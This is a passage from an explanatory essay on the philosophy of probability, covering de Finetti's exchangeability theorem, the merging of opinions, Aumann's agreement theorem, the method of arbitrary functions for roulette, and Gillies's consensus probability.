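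The statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms conclude, in a passage Schwarz quotes, that "if we dispense with objective chance, nothing is lost". Skyrms calls this a pragmatic reduction of chance. It describes what someone who seems unsure about a chance believes about outcomes, but it doesn't define the statement "the chance of heads is 0.8". *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) stresses that such a person reasons only "as if" there were an unknown distribution.

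Another advantage of the theorem is that it removes the puzzle of how outcomes could be evidence about the unknown chance. Someone who believed in basic chances had to assume that tosses are independent once we know the chance, and that the chance should guide credence. In de Finetti's version, both follow from exchangeability, because θ appears only as the factor by which we multiply for each head.

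"Nothing is lost" is true only of predictions. Schwarz points out that scientists also state laws, such as "radium-227 has a half-life of 42 seconds", and that a strict follower of de Finetti could not make such a statement. He has proposed a way to keep these statements while still explaining beliefs about chance in terms of beliefs about outcomes. Herrmann and colleagues claim less than Diaconis and Skyrms. They say the theorem shows that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need chances, which leaves open whether chances exist.

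Von Mises had to assume that the frequencies in a collective converge. The theorem implies that someone whose credences are exchangeable must give probability 1 to the frequency of heads converging in an endless series, although they may have no idea what the limit is. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* calls this a subjective explanation of limiting frequencies. It adds that, under mild conditions, a person's credences increasingly concentrate around the frequency they have observed, and it presents this as a solution to Hume's problem of why the future should resemble the past. That seems to claim too much, because the theorem shows that people with exchangeable credences must expect the future to resemble the past, but not that they will be right.

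For the agreement proposal, the theorem narrows what people can disagree about. Two people who both consider a coin's tosses exchangeable can differ only in μ, their opinions about a long-run frequency. The theorem doesn't establish whether shared evidence would bring those opinions together.

### Where the theorem fails

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both without putting the first back. Red-then-blue and blue-then-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws, each with the same chance θ of red, gives these probabilities. Two reds are impossible, so the average of θ² would have to be 0, which puts all the weight on θ = 0. But two blues are also impossible, which would put all the weight on θ = 1. Diaconis used an example like this to show that de Finetti's theorem can fail for finite series.

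In a mixture of independent draws, drawing a red ball either raises the probability that the next ball is red or leaves it unchanged. Here, though, the first red ball makes a second one impossible.

The two draws also can't be part of a longer exchangeable series. If there were a third draw, exchangeability would require every pair of draws to differ in colour, as the first two do, but with only two colours, at least two of the three draws must match. The exact theorem applies only to people who would keep treating the trials symmetrically however many there were.

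For finite series, an approximate version survives. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, showed that a short exchangeable series is almost a mixture of independent trials if it can be extended to a much longer one. He and David Freedman then found how large the error can be, in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose that n trials are exchangeable and each has c possible outcomes. For the first k trials, some mixture of independent trials lies within a distance of

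2ck/n.

Definitions of "distance" differ by a factor of two. Gavalakis and colleagues define it as twice the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two descriptions. Tang (2023), in *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, leaves out the doubling, and his bound for exchangeable trials is ck/n. Both versions imply that no probability is wrong by more than ck/n, which is 2k/n for a coin.

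For the first ten cards from a shuffled pack of 500 red and 500 black cards, the error is at most 2 × 10/1,000, or 0.02, so a player could treat them much like coin tosses. For the urn with two balls, the same calculation gives a limit of 2, which is no restriction because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

An error of 0.02 could still matter greatly for an event with a probability of 0.001. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026) improve on this in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, which is mainly about the quantum version of the theorem. For the first ten cards, their result guarantees a mixture that gives every event at least 98% of its probability in the shuffled pack. The mixture can't give a rare event a probability that is far too low, although it may give one that is too high.

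The approximation fails for the whole pack, because anyone who deals all the cards is certain to see exactly 500 red ones. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, makes this point with 1,000 coin tosses. If the tosses are independent and have the same probability of heads, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52%, whatever the coin's bias. Exactly 500 heads would therefore be statistically significant evidence against independent tosses, but no evidence against exchangeable ones.

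The difference is even greater when there are many possible outcomes. Someone who shuffles seven numbered cards and deals them all is certain to see seven different numbers. If they instead made seven independent draws, putting each card back, the numbers would all be different less than 1% of the time.

Vovk agrees with Kolmogorov that nobody ever observes an infinite series, but he still considers de Finetti's theorem relevant to experience. It applies when nobody fixes the number of trials in advance, so that the series could always continue. This assumption is reasonable for coin tosses, but much less so for a pack of cards. Mathematicians can restore an exact formula for every finite series by allowing μ to take negative values, but Vovk considers this a curiosity with no implications for testing hypotheses. It is also unclear what a negative credence could be.

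### Trials that differ in relevant ways

People often know something about the trials that makes full exchangeability unreasonable. A doctor who tests a drug on men and women may suspect that it works better for one sex, so the doctor need not consider it equally probable that a woman recovers and a man doesn't as that a man recovers and a woman doesn't. But the doctor may still think that the order of results within each sex is irrelevant.

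De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. It has its own representation theorem, which here involves two unknown numbers, one for each group. The weights can link these numbers, so results in one group affect expectations about the other. Suppose the doctor thinks it equally likely that the drug helps 80% of women and 70% of men, or only 20% of women and 30% of men. Before the trial, the doctor's credence that any given patient will recover is 0.5. If the first woman recovers, that credence rises to 0.68 for the next woman and 0.62 for the first man.

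According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti saw partial exchangeability as a kind of reasoning by analogy. The men resemble the women closely enough for the women's results to count as evidence about the men, but not at full weight.

This makes the theorem useful in many more cases, but someone still has to choose the groups. The doctor could also divide the patients by age, weight or medical history. This is the reference class problem again, and a personalist has to decide which differences between people matter.

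### Why treat the trials alike?

Coherence doesn't require exchangeability, and de Finetti didn't regard exchangeability as a rule of rationality. Jeffrey (2004), in *Updating on Statistics*, describes it as a particular initial state of mind, which people revise as data come in. He thinks there is no general procedure for finding probabilities that fit one's state of mind, and compares looking for them to trying on shoes.

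Schwarz argues that exchangeability is often a poor fit. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, he imagines that the first 20 tosses strictly alternate, beginning with heads:

HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT.

He thinks that the next toss is more likely to land heads, because the alternation may well continue. He then compares this series with one that has no obvious pattern:

THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT.

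It also has ten heads and ten tails, but gives no reason to expect heads rather than tails. Someone with exchangeable credences must make the same prediction in both cases, since only the number of heads can affect that prediction.

The objection is strong even for someone who starts out very sceptical about patterns. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of one in a million to the tosses alternating forever, starting with heads, and is otherwise certain that the coin is fair. A fair coin produces this particular series of 20 results about once in a million attempts. After seeing it, the observer should be slightly more than 50% confident in the alternating pattern, and about 76% confident that the next toss will land heads. An observer with an even spread of weight would be 50% confident of heads.

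Skyrms and Jeffrey suggest using weaker symmetries. Markov exchangeability, for example, requires equal credence only in series that begin with the same result and have the same number of each kind of step, such as from heads to tails. This allows different credences in Schwarz's two series, because the first never has the same result twice in a row. But it can still miss longer patterns. It requires equal credence in HHTHHTHHT, which repeats the same three results, and HHHHTHTHT, because both begin with heads and have the same number of each kind of step. Schwarz doubts that rational credences have any of these symmetries, because a sensible person gives some credence to a fixed chance, some to patterns and some to processes in which each result depends on the last.

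He suggests, as a possible repair, that a person could list a finite number of definite patterns and set them aside. Their credences on the assumption that the series follows none of these patterns may be symmetric enough for the theorem to work. The person would then be undecided between the patterns and various apparent chances. This handles the alternating coin well, but it makes exchangeability a feature of only part of a person's beliefs. It also leaves the person to decide which patterns belong on the list.

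Schwarz gives a different answer in *De Finetti's Gambit*. An ideal reasoner might not have symmetric credences. One proposed ideal, the universal prior of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, has very few symmetries, but no computer could calculate it. Human memory is limited, and 50 tosses can turn out in 2⁵⁰ ways (more than a quadrillion), so nobody could store a separate credence for each and revise them all after every toss.

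Exchangeability makes the task manageable, because a person can store just two numbers, adding 1 to the first after each head and 1 to the second after each tail. Their credence in heads is then the first number divided by the sum of the two. Both numbers might start at 1, which gives the even spread described above. Schwarz suggests that human brains use something like this method, and that chances seem real to us because of how our brains store information.

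This is a plausible explanation of why people often ignore order, but it remains a conjecture about the brain. Limited memory also doesn't favour exchangeability over every other simple method. Someone who expects each result to repeat the previous one with probability 0.9 needs to remember even less, and their credences are not exchangeable. To explain why people treat coin tosses as exchangeable but not the weather on successive days, we also need to consider what they know about both.

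### Does exchangeability assume a chance?

According to a realist about chance, physicists consider the decays of radium atoms exchangeable because they think the atoms have the same kind of nucleus, and therefore the same chance of decaying. If half of a sample turned out to be a different isotope, they would stop treating all the atoms alike. On this view, de Finetti's theorem only recovers the common chance that the physicists had already assumed.

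One commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues says that exchangeability always depends on background knowledge. We might not consider a series of heads and tails exchangeable if we didn't know that it came from a coin, or if we knew exactly how each toss began. The commenter would rather base the unknown probability on an understanding of the physical situation than treat it as a mathematical fiction.

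A personalist can agree about the background knowledge but deny that it has to include chances. The physicists know that the nuclei are alike and know of nothing that would help them predict which atom will decay first, which is enough reason to treat the atoms symmetrically. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that, for de Finetti, exchangeability expresses a person's information and is not a physical property of the trials. Someone who believes that every coin toss is determined in advance can still consider the tosses exchangeable if they can't measure how each one begins. If they can later measure this, they will give up the symmetry without supposing that the coin has changed.

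The urn with one red and one blue ball also supports the personalist. The two draws are exchangeable, but nobody explains this by saying that each has the same fixed chance of red regardless of the other's result. A person can therefore judge trials exchangeable without first believing in the kind of common chance that appears in the theorem.

The realist can still ask why treating trials symmetrically works so much better in some cases than in others. People who treat radium atoms as exchangeable predict the number of decays very well, but people who treated the arrivals of Hoefer's 09:37 train as exchangeable would predict badly every Friday. The realist says this is because the atoms share a chance and the arrivals do not. A personalist can say only that experience has taught people which differences matter, though realists rely on the same experience to decide which things share a chance.

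## Why people who start with different beliefs come to agree

Two people may both treat a coin's tosses as exchangeable and still disagree widely about how often it will land heads. Three things can lead them to agree. They may see the same data. They may start with the same prior and then learn each other's current opinions. Or the physics of the toss may ensure that their different opinions about how it begins hardly affect their credence in heads.

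### Learning from the same tosses

Statisticians often describe an opinion about a coin with a beta distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a and b. Someone with a Beta(a, b) prior predicts as if they had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n real tosses, their credence in heads on the next toss is

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

Beta(1, 1) spreads weight evenly between 0 and 1. Beta(50, 50) suits someone who thinks the coin is probably close to fair. The table compares a person with each of these priors and a third person who is certain that the coin is fair.

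| Results so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(50, 50) | Certain the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.500 |

The first two people start with the same credence, but after ten tosses their credences differ by 15 percentage points. As the tosses continue, the real ones gradually outweigh the imaginary ones. A hundred imaginary tosses have a large effect on a person's credence after ten real tosses, but very little after 10,000. If 70% of tosses continue to land heads, the two credences come within one percentage point of each other after about 1,860 tosses.

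The third person remains certain that the coin is fair, although a fair coin would produce 7,000 or more heads in fewer than one in 10³⁵⁰ such series. Bayes' rule can't raise a credence of 0, and this person gave a credence of 0 to every other kind of coin.

The physicist Mark Srednicki thinks shared data can make a probability objective, in the sense that "almost all observers agree on it". In *Subjective and Objective Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, he adds that we can identify the exceptions before the data arrive, because their priors vary steeply from one possible value to the next. This makes leaving them out of the consensus less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who has measured a coin very carefully may have good reason for a steep prior.

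### The merging theorem

The statistician David Blackwell and the mathematician Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. It does not require exchangeability or even repeated trials of the same kind.

Suppose that Paula and Quentin watch the same endless series of results, and that P and Q are their credences. After n results, compare their credences in every event that could still happen, including complicated ones such as "heads will come up at least 60 times in the next 100 tosses". Let d(n) be the largest difference:

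d(n) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A given the first n results) − Q(A given the first n results)|.

Strictly, d(n) is the smallest number that no difference exceeds. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem states that if Quentin gives probability 0 to everything to which Paula gives probability 0, then Quentin gives probability 1 to d(n) shrinking to zero. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, say more simply that Quentin expects to merge with Paula. If the condition also holds in reverse, Paula expects to merge with Quentin too.

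The proof uses the probability Quentin gave to the results so far, divided by the probability Paula gave them. Under the theorem's condition, Quentin is certain that this ratio will settle down to a positive number. Each new result multiplies the ratio by Quentin's credence in that result divided by Paula's. If the ratio has almost stopped changing, these two credences must be almost equal. The same idea extends from the next result to the whole future, but the proof takes more work.

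QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, gives an example of how slow agreement can be. A sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior starts with a credence of 0.11 in heads, and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior with 0.89. A simulated coin with a 0.65 chance of heads then lands heads in 64.3% of 600 tosses. The probability the optimist assigned to the actual sequence of tosses is about 59 times the probability the sceptic assigned to it. If the long-run frequency of heads is 0.65, that ratio will settle at about 76.

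After the 600 tosses, the sceptic's credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.635 and the optimist's is about 0.647, which is close enough for most purposes. But d(n) is still 0.23. For example, the optimist's credence that the long-run frequency is above 64.1% is about 0.62, while the sceptic's is only about 0.38. People can therefore agree closely about the next toss while disagreeing substantially about the distant future.

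The agreement proposal mainly requires people to agree about frequencies over series of practical length, so agreement about the next few results may be enough. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer defined a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the next result. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) examines which series lead to this agreement when the forecasters' credences could be calculated by a computer. Roughly, these are the series that would pass every computable test of randomness, where one forecaster's credences determine what counts as random.

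### "Almost surely" according to whom?

The theorem's conclusion is that opinions merge "almost surely", which means with probability 1. A personalist recognises no probabilities except people's credences, so this can only mean that Quentin is certain opinions will merge, and the theorem doesn't rule out his being wrong.

The theorem allows exceptions to which both people give probability 0, and this matters for QuantEcon's simulated coin. The sceptic and the optimist both spread their weight continuously, so each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65, and the coin could be one of these exceptions. Their beliefs do merge, but proving it requires a different theorem.

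Nielsen and Stewart report that the philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about a related theorem, which is supposed to show that Bayesians converge to the truth. In Glymour's view, the theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will converge to it. The philosopher John Earman wrote that the phrase "almost surely" can hide unpleasant facts.

If the coin has a chance of exactly 0.65, someone who knew this would be certain that the long-run frequency will be 0.65. The sceptic and the optimist give that frequency probability 0, however many tosses they see. Their forecasts of the entire future therefore merge with each other but never with those of the person who knows the chance. Their forecasts of the next toss do approach 0.65, so a defender of the agreement proposal can reasonably reply that the remaining difference has no practical importance.

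### What the theorem's condition excludes

In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (2012), the statistician Giovanni Parmigiani summarizes the result: "rational (and not too opinionated) agents" will agree given enough common data. This is a good first description, but the condition is more demanding than the phrase suggests. The person with the even spread of weight hardly seems opinionated, yet they give probability 0 to the long-run frequency being exactly one half, while the person who is certain the coin is fair gives it probability 1.

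The condition can also hold in only one direction. Suppose Paula gives a probability of 0.1 to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over the possible biases. Quentin is certain that it is fair, so he expects Paula to come to agree with him. Paula is only 10% confident that they will ever agree. If the coin isn't fair, the tosses will eventually convince her that it isn't, but Quentin will never change his mind. Nielsen and Stewart prove that, under a weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins used, people must still be certain that they will end up either agreeing, as Paula and Quentin will if the coin is fair, or polarised, as they will if it isn't.

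*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient for complete merging, so it can't be weakened much without losing the guarantee. Nielsen and Stewart object that the condition presupposes a great deal of agreement at the start, and that people can be rational without meeting it. When there are infinitely many possible series, everyone has to give probability 0 to some events, and coherence doesn't determine which ones.

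In *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging*, Miller and Sanchirico consider the space of all possible priors and argue that pairs of people who have any chance of merging, even about the next result, are the exception. This is a useful warning against treating the condition as a technicality. But nobody has ever held most of the priors in that space, so we can learn little from this about how often real people agree. Earman suggested that scientists who give probability 0 to the same hypotheses belong to one scientific community, and that theories of scientific inference should apply to each such community separately. Nielsen and Stewart reply that if we define a scientific community this way, we can't then offer its members' agreement as a discovery about science.

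Scientists often make the condition easier to meet by agreeing on a statistical model. For example, physicists may agree that each atom in a sample has the same fixed but unknown probability of decaying within a year, and disagree only about its value. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), their forecasts then merge if their priors give probability 0 to the same sets of values. This requirement is modest, but it applies only once they agree on the model.

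People who agree on a model also agree on a judgment about symmetry, and if they differ on that judgment, more data may not bring them together. Suppose Paula treats the tosses of a coin as exchangeable and starts with her credence spread evenly over the possible chances of heads. Quentin thinks each result may depend on the previous one, so he keeps separate counts for tosses that follow heads and tosses that follow tails, and starts with an even spread for each. Both start with a credence of 0.5 in heads. The coin then alternates, beginning with heads. After 20 tosses, Paula's credence that the next toss will land heads is still 0.5, while Quentin's is 10/11, or about 0.91. After 1,000 tosses, hers is 0.5 and his is 0.998, so seeing the same data has moved them further apart.

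If Paula had given Quentin's model even a small probability, the same data would have led her to adopt it. People who want to learn from one another therefore have good reason to give each other's models some probability from the start.

### No deadline

The merging theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, drawing each coin's bias at random from the sceptic's prior. After 500 tosses, d(n) averaged 0.49. After 2,000, it still averaged 0.30 and was highest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely improbable.

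Evidence can even increase disagreement between people who reason perfectly well. In a weather version of an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt, Paula's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.1 and Quentin's is 0.9. A ticket pays if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. Both give the ticket a 0.5 probability of paying. Then they see the coin land heads. The ticket now pays only if it rains, so Paula's credence that it will pay falls to 0.1 and Quentin's rises to 0.9.

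The coin in this example only exposes a disagreement that was already there, but the example still shows that we can't infer that someone is irrational just because shared evidence has pushed people apart. Psychologists have sometimes made this inference. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed the same conflicting studies of the death penalty to people who disagreed about whether it deters crime, and both sides became more confident in their views. Nielsen and Stewart claim only that this result is compatible with good reasoning, not that these people reasoned well. Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that public information can even polarise Bayesians permanently on several issues at once.

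Vovk (2023) proves in *Convergence of opinions* that two people's forecasts must converge unless at least one of them fails a test based on betting. The proof does not rely on either person's certainty.

### Shared priors and private evidence

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that people have different priors but share evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered people who share a prior but have different evidence. His agreement theorem states that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, both know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

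An example with nine cards, numbered 1 to 9, shows how the theorem works. Someone draws a card at random, and it is the 1. Paula learns only whether the card is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Quentin learns only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or is the 9. Both want to know whether it is either of two cards, the 3 or the 4.

1. Paula knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces a credence of 1/3.
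2. Quentin knows that the card is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he announces a credence of 1/2. If the card had been a 5 or higher, he would have announced 0, so everyone now knows that it is 4 or lower.
3. Paula announces 1/3 again. If the card had been the 4, she would now be certain of it and would have announced 1. Quentin can therefore rule out the 4.
4. Quentin now knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, and he announces 1/3.

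After the second step, Paula and Quentin have heard each other's credences but still disagree, because Quentin doesn't yet know how Paula will respond to his announcement. In *The Quantum Agreement Theorem*, which is mainly about quantum observers, García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026) point out that no finite number of levels of "she knows that he knows" is enough to guarantee agreement.

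People can agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Paula sees one coin toss and Quentin sees another, and they want to know whether the results match. Each has a credence of 1/2 that they do, and this is common knowledge, so they agree. Yet if they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

Aumann's assumptions are very demanding. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four that his proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. Three of them require it to be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by conditioning that prior on their evidence, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Few real conversations meet these standards. But García Díaz and colleagues show that people's disagreement still has a definite limit if their starting points differ or they are only nearly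 certain of each other's opinions.

For a personalist, the assumption of a common prior is the hardest to justify. De Finetti thought that equally reasonable people could have different priors, and people who do can openly disagree forever. Shared data may bring their credences closer, although people with very firm priors would need a lot of it. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the people who started with the Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) priors have nearly the same credence in heads on the next toss. Aumann's theorem then helps explain why small amounts of private evidence needn't make them disagree for long, but it can't explain how the initial agreement arose.

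### Why opinions about the start may not matter

People who have never seen a particular roulette wheel, and have had no chance to compare opinions, still agree that it is about equally likely to stop on red or black. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained this agreement by the physics of the wheel. Johannes von Kries had described the same idea some years earlier, with less mathematics. The idea became known as the method of arbitrary functions, and the philosopher Michael Strevens has developed it in detail.

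Suppose the starting speed of a spin, on a scale from 0 to 1, completely determines where the wheel stops. The scale consists of 100 equal strips that alternate between red and black, starting with red. A speed in a black strip makes the wheel stop on black.

Paula considers all speeds equally probable, so her credence in black is exactly 0.5. Quentin thinks fast spins are more common. His credences have the density 2x, so his credence in any small range of speeds around x is 2x times the width of the range. His credence that the speed is above 0.5 is 0.75, while Paula's is 0.5, but his credence in black is only 0.505. They differ by 25 percentage points about the speed but by only half a point about the colour. With 1,000 strips, his credence in black would be 0.5005, and they would differ about the colour by a twentieth of a point.

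This happens because each black strip is next to a red one, and Quentin's density is almost the same in both. The difference between neighbouring strips depends on how steep the density is. If its slope is never more than L in either direction, and there are N strips in equal numbers of each colour, then

the credence in black differs from 1/2 by at most L/(4N).

Quentin's density has a slope of 2, so with 100 strips his credence differs from 1/2 by 0.005, the maximum possible for that slope. For his credence to reach 0.6, his density would have to be at least 20 times as steep in some places.

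Real wheels behave much the same way. In *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, Gallow describes a wheel with 36 pockets, each 10 degrees wide, which slows down at a constant rate r. If it starts at speed V, it turns through V²/(2r) degrees before it stops. A wheel that starts at 360 degrees per second and loses 20 degrees per second every second therefore makes exactly nine turns. Starting 0.15% faster would take it about 10 degrees further, enough to change the colour.

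Gallow gives a similar analysis of a coin toss, taken from the mathematician Joseph Keller, in which the result depends on how fast the coin rises and spins. This kind of analysis can also correct opinions that everyone shares. Diaconis and colleagues accounted for the coin's wobble and found that a coin has about a 51% chance of landing with the same side up as it started.

According to Gallow, the personalist statistician Leonard Savage treated the probabilities of roulette as a case of wide agreement, because people with very different opinions about the wheel's speed can have nearly the same credence in black. This is close to the agreement proposal, and it has one advantage over the argument from shared data, since people can agree without first seeing thousands of results.

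It also helps to explain frequencies. One croupier may usually spin fast and another slowly, but if each one's speeds are spread fairly smoothly across many narrow strips, both will produce black about half the time.

### Which opinions must we rule out?

Despite its name, the method of arbitrary functions doesn't work for every density. Someone whose density covers only the black strips will be certain of black. Savage accepted that his argument doesn't apply to a person who feels sure of the second decimal place of the speed, an opinion that coherence allows.

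One response is to consider limiting cases. Poincaré showed that as the number of pockets grows without limit, the probability of black approaches 1/2 for any continuous density, however steep. Eberhard Hopf showed the same for a wheel whose friction shrinks towards zero, and Keller considered ever faster tosses. Gallow rejects this response because actual wheels have a fixed number of pockets and spin at modest speeds. He points out that near the speed of light, the wheel and its pointer would vaporise in a thermonuclear explosion. Results about limiting cases therefore don't establish what a gambler should expect from an actual wheel.

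Strevens instead sets conditions on the actual wheel and the actual density. The physics must be "microconstant", meaning that in every small region of starting conditions, about the same proportion leads to black. The density must be "macroperiodic", meaning that it is nearly level within each small region, though it can vary greatly between regions.

The second requirement does depend on a judgment about probability, as a critic could object, but the judgment is a weak one. Gallow suggests a general rule that people should not distinguish sharply between very similar possibilities unless they have evidence that does so. This is much weaker than requiring them to consider all possibilities equally probable. In the example of the cube factory, spreading probability evenly over lengths, areas or volumes gave very different answers. The same ambiguity hardly matters for the wheel. The energy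 of the spin is proportional to the square of the speed, so spreading probability evenly over energies gives Quentin's density of 2x. An even spread over speeds therefore gives an answer of 0.5, and an even spread over energies gives 0.505.

A critic could still describe the starting conditions with a bizarre quantity, chosen so that a probability density that is smooth over that quantity is jagged over speed. Gallow replies that the laws of motion use quantities such as speed and mass, and that everyone has to explain why these are more natural, whatever they think about chance. This is reasonable, but it makes the method depend on natural properties, a dependence that critics disliked in Lewis's best-system account.

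Personalists can say that people agree about roulette because hardly anyone has detailed opinions about the exact speed of a spin. Someone with a reliable speed sensor would have such opinions, and would no longer agree with the other gamblers. With this explanation, personalists don't need to defend a rule about reasonable opinions.

### Is this chance in a deterministic world?

In this model, the starting speed determines the colour, so Schaffer would say that the chance of black is 0 or 1 and that 1/2 reflects only our ignorance. A coin-tossing machine that Diaconis and colleagues built makes this view tempting, because it controls the toss so precisely that a coin placed in it heads up lands heads. Gallow considers the machine decisive evidence against Lewis's suggestion that microscopic chances make an ordinary coin toss a matter of chance.

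Probability seems to involve more than ignorance. A casino that uses a loaded die can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody knew it was loaded, because whether the die is fair depends on how its mass is distributed.

According to Gallow, the philosopher Wayne Myrvold combines these two ideas. For Myrvold, the relevant credences are those that reasonable people would have if they knew the physics of the wheel and formed an opinion about its starting speed. This improves on Savage's account, since many gamblers know little about the physics and have never thought about the speed. Gallow objects that a reasonable person might also have misleading evidence that the wheel will stop on black. That evidence should raise their credence in black without raising the chance. Gallow therefore defines the chance using the credences that would be reasonable before getting any evidence about the start,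 combined with the true physics.

On Gallow's account, a statement about chance is partly a description of the world and partly a claim about what it is reasonable to expect. Everyone could be wrong about the chance, because everyone could be wrong about the physics. With a few further assumptions about rationality, Gallow can also derive a version of the Principal Principle and so explain why such chances should guide credence.

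The philosopher Jenann Ismael goes further towards objectivity. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* defends objective general probabilities in deterministic physics, such as the probability that a baseball hitting a window at 40 miles an hour will break it. These are probabilities that a system picked from one range of physical states will be in, or end up in, another range. They are objective at least in the sense that they differ from the credences of whoever uses the theory and can guide those credences. Ismael argues that we can't do without them, because nobody ever knows the exact state of every particle. (She reserves the word "chance" for the single-case probabilities of quantum theory.)

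This shows that people who make predictions need some probabilities over the possible states. It is less clear that facts about the world determine which probabilities are right. For the roulette wheel, this matters little in practice, because any fairly smooth density gives nearly the same answer. The pattern of narrow strips is indisputably objective, and it explains why people's opinions affect the answer so little.

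The philosopher Barry Loewer asks how anyone's ignorance of a gas's starting state could explain what the gas does. Gallow agrees that it can't. He holds that the physics explains the gas's behavior, and that facts about reasonable credence show only that the result was to be expected. This answer seems incomplete. The physics of the wheel is compatible with a croupier whose speeds happen to produce black every time. To explain why about half of last year's spins were black, we also need the fact that the actual speeds were spread fairly smoothly. This is a fact about frequencies, and reasonable expectations don't make it true.

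The method also sometimes gives more than one answer. Gallow imagines a slot machine that calculates each result from a starting number, called a seed. For about one seed in 1,000, the machine pays out on its 300th pull. The owners picked six possible seeds at random and rolled a die to choose one of them, and exactly one of the six leads to a payout on that pull. The chance of a payout is 1/1,000 if we start the analysis from the seed, but 1/6 if we start from the motion of the die.

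Gallow accepts both figures as genuine chances. He says that someone who knows the whole story should use 1/6, which is clearly the right bet, because knowing that one of the six seeds wins is inadmissible evidence relative to 1/1,000. But a gambler who knows only how the machine turns seeds into results should use 1/1,000, so people have to agree on what they know before they can use the physics to reach the same number.

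## Consensus as the belief of a group

In 1991, Gillies proposed that when people come to agree about a probability, the agreed figure is a probability in its own right, which belongs to the group. We can also describe the agreement as several individual credences that happen to match. Gillies and the economist Grazia Ietto-Gillies called the group's probability intersubjective or consensus probability. His argument for it extends the sure-loss argument from one person to several.

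### Two prices and one purse

Suppose Paula and Quentin share a bank account. Paula's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 and Quentin's is 0.6. An opponent pays Paula 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and sells Quentin an identical ticket for 0.60.

| Trade | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Paula sells a ticket for 0.40 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Quentin buys a ticket for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Change in their joint account | −0.20 | −0.20 |

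Each of them considers their own trade fair, and neither has broken any rule of probability. But their account loses 0.20 whatever the weather.

The same thing happens with any two different prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the term "betting quotient" for a price expressed as a share of the stake, which is the amount a winning ticket pays. Let the stake be S, Paula's betting quotient p and Quentin's q. If it rains, Paula's trade changes the account by pS − S and Quentin's by S − qS. If it stays dry, the changes are pS and −qS. In both cases the total is

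(p − q) × S.

The account therefore loses money if q is greater than p. If p is greater, the opponent buys from Quentin and sells to Paula instead, so the account is protected only if the prices are equal. In a larger group, an opponent can exploit any two members whose prices differ, so all members need the same price. Their common prices must also obey the rules of probability, or the opponent could guarantee the group a loss in the same way as for one person.

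Gillies sets two conditions for a group to have a consensus probability. Its members must have a common interest, so that one member's loss matters to the others. They must also communicate enough to reach a consensus, since Paula and Quentin can't agree on a common price if neither knows what the other is offering. In passages quoted in the blog post *Donald Gillies on Keynes & Uncertainty* (2022), Gillies gives religious sects, political parties and scientific schools of thought as examples of groups with a common outlook.

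### From one person's opinion to a fact of nature

Gillies places consensus probabilities between Keynes's view and Ramsey's. Keynes's idea of a single rational credence is hard to reconcile with how often reasonable, well-informed people disagree. Ramsey's theory allows for this disagreement, but Gillies thinks it makes belief too private, because people form many of their opinions as members of groups. A consensus probability measures belief, so it is not a fact about nature. It is not purely personal either, because one member's change of mind does not by itself change the consensus.

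Gillies, in *Philosophical Theories of Probability*, combines this idea with his propensity theory. The blog post *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 8* (2014) summarizes the resulting range of probabilities:

| Kind of probability | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully subjective | One person's credence | A porter's price for a football result |
| Intersubjective | The consensus of a group | Investors' shared expectations about a new mine |
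| Artefactual | A feature of the material world that people helped to create | The probabilities of a game of chance or a repeatable experiment |
| Fully objective | A feature of nature that does not depend on people | The probability that a radioactive atom will decay |

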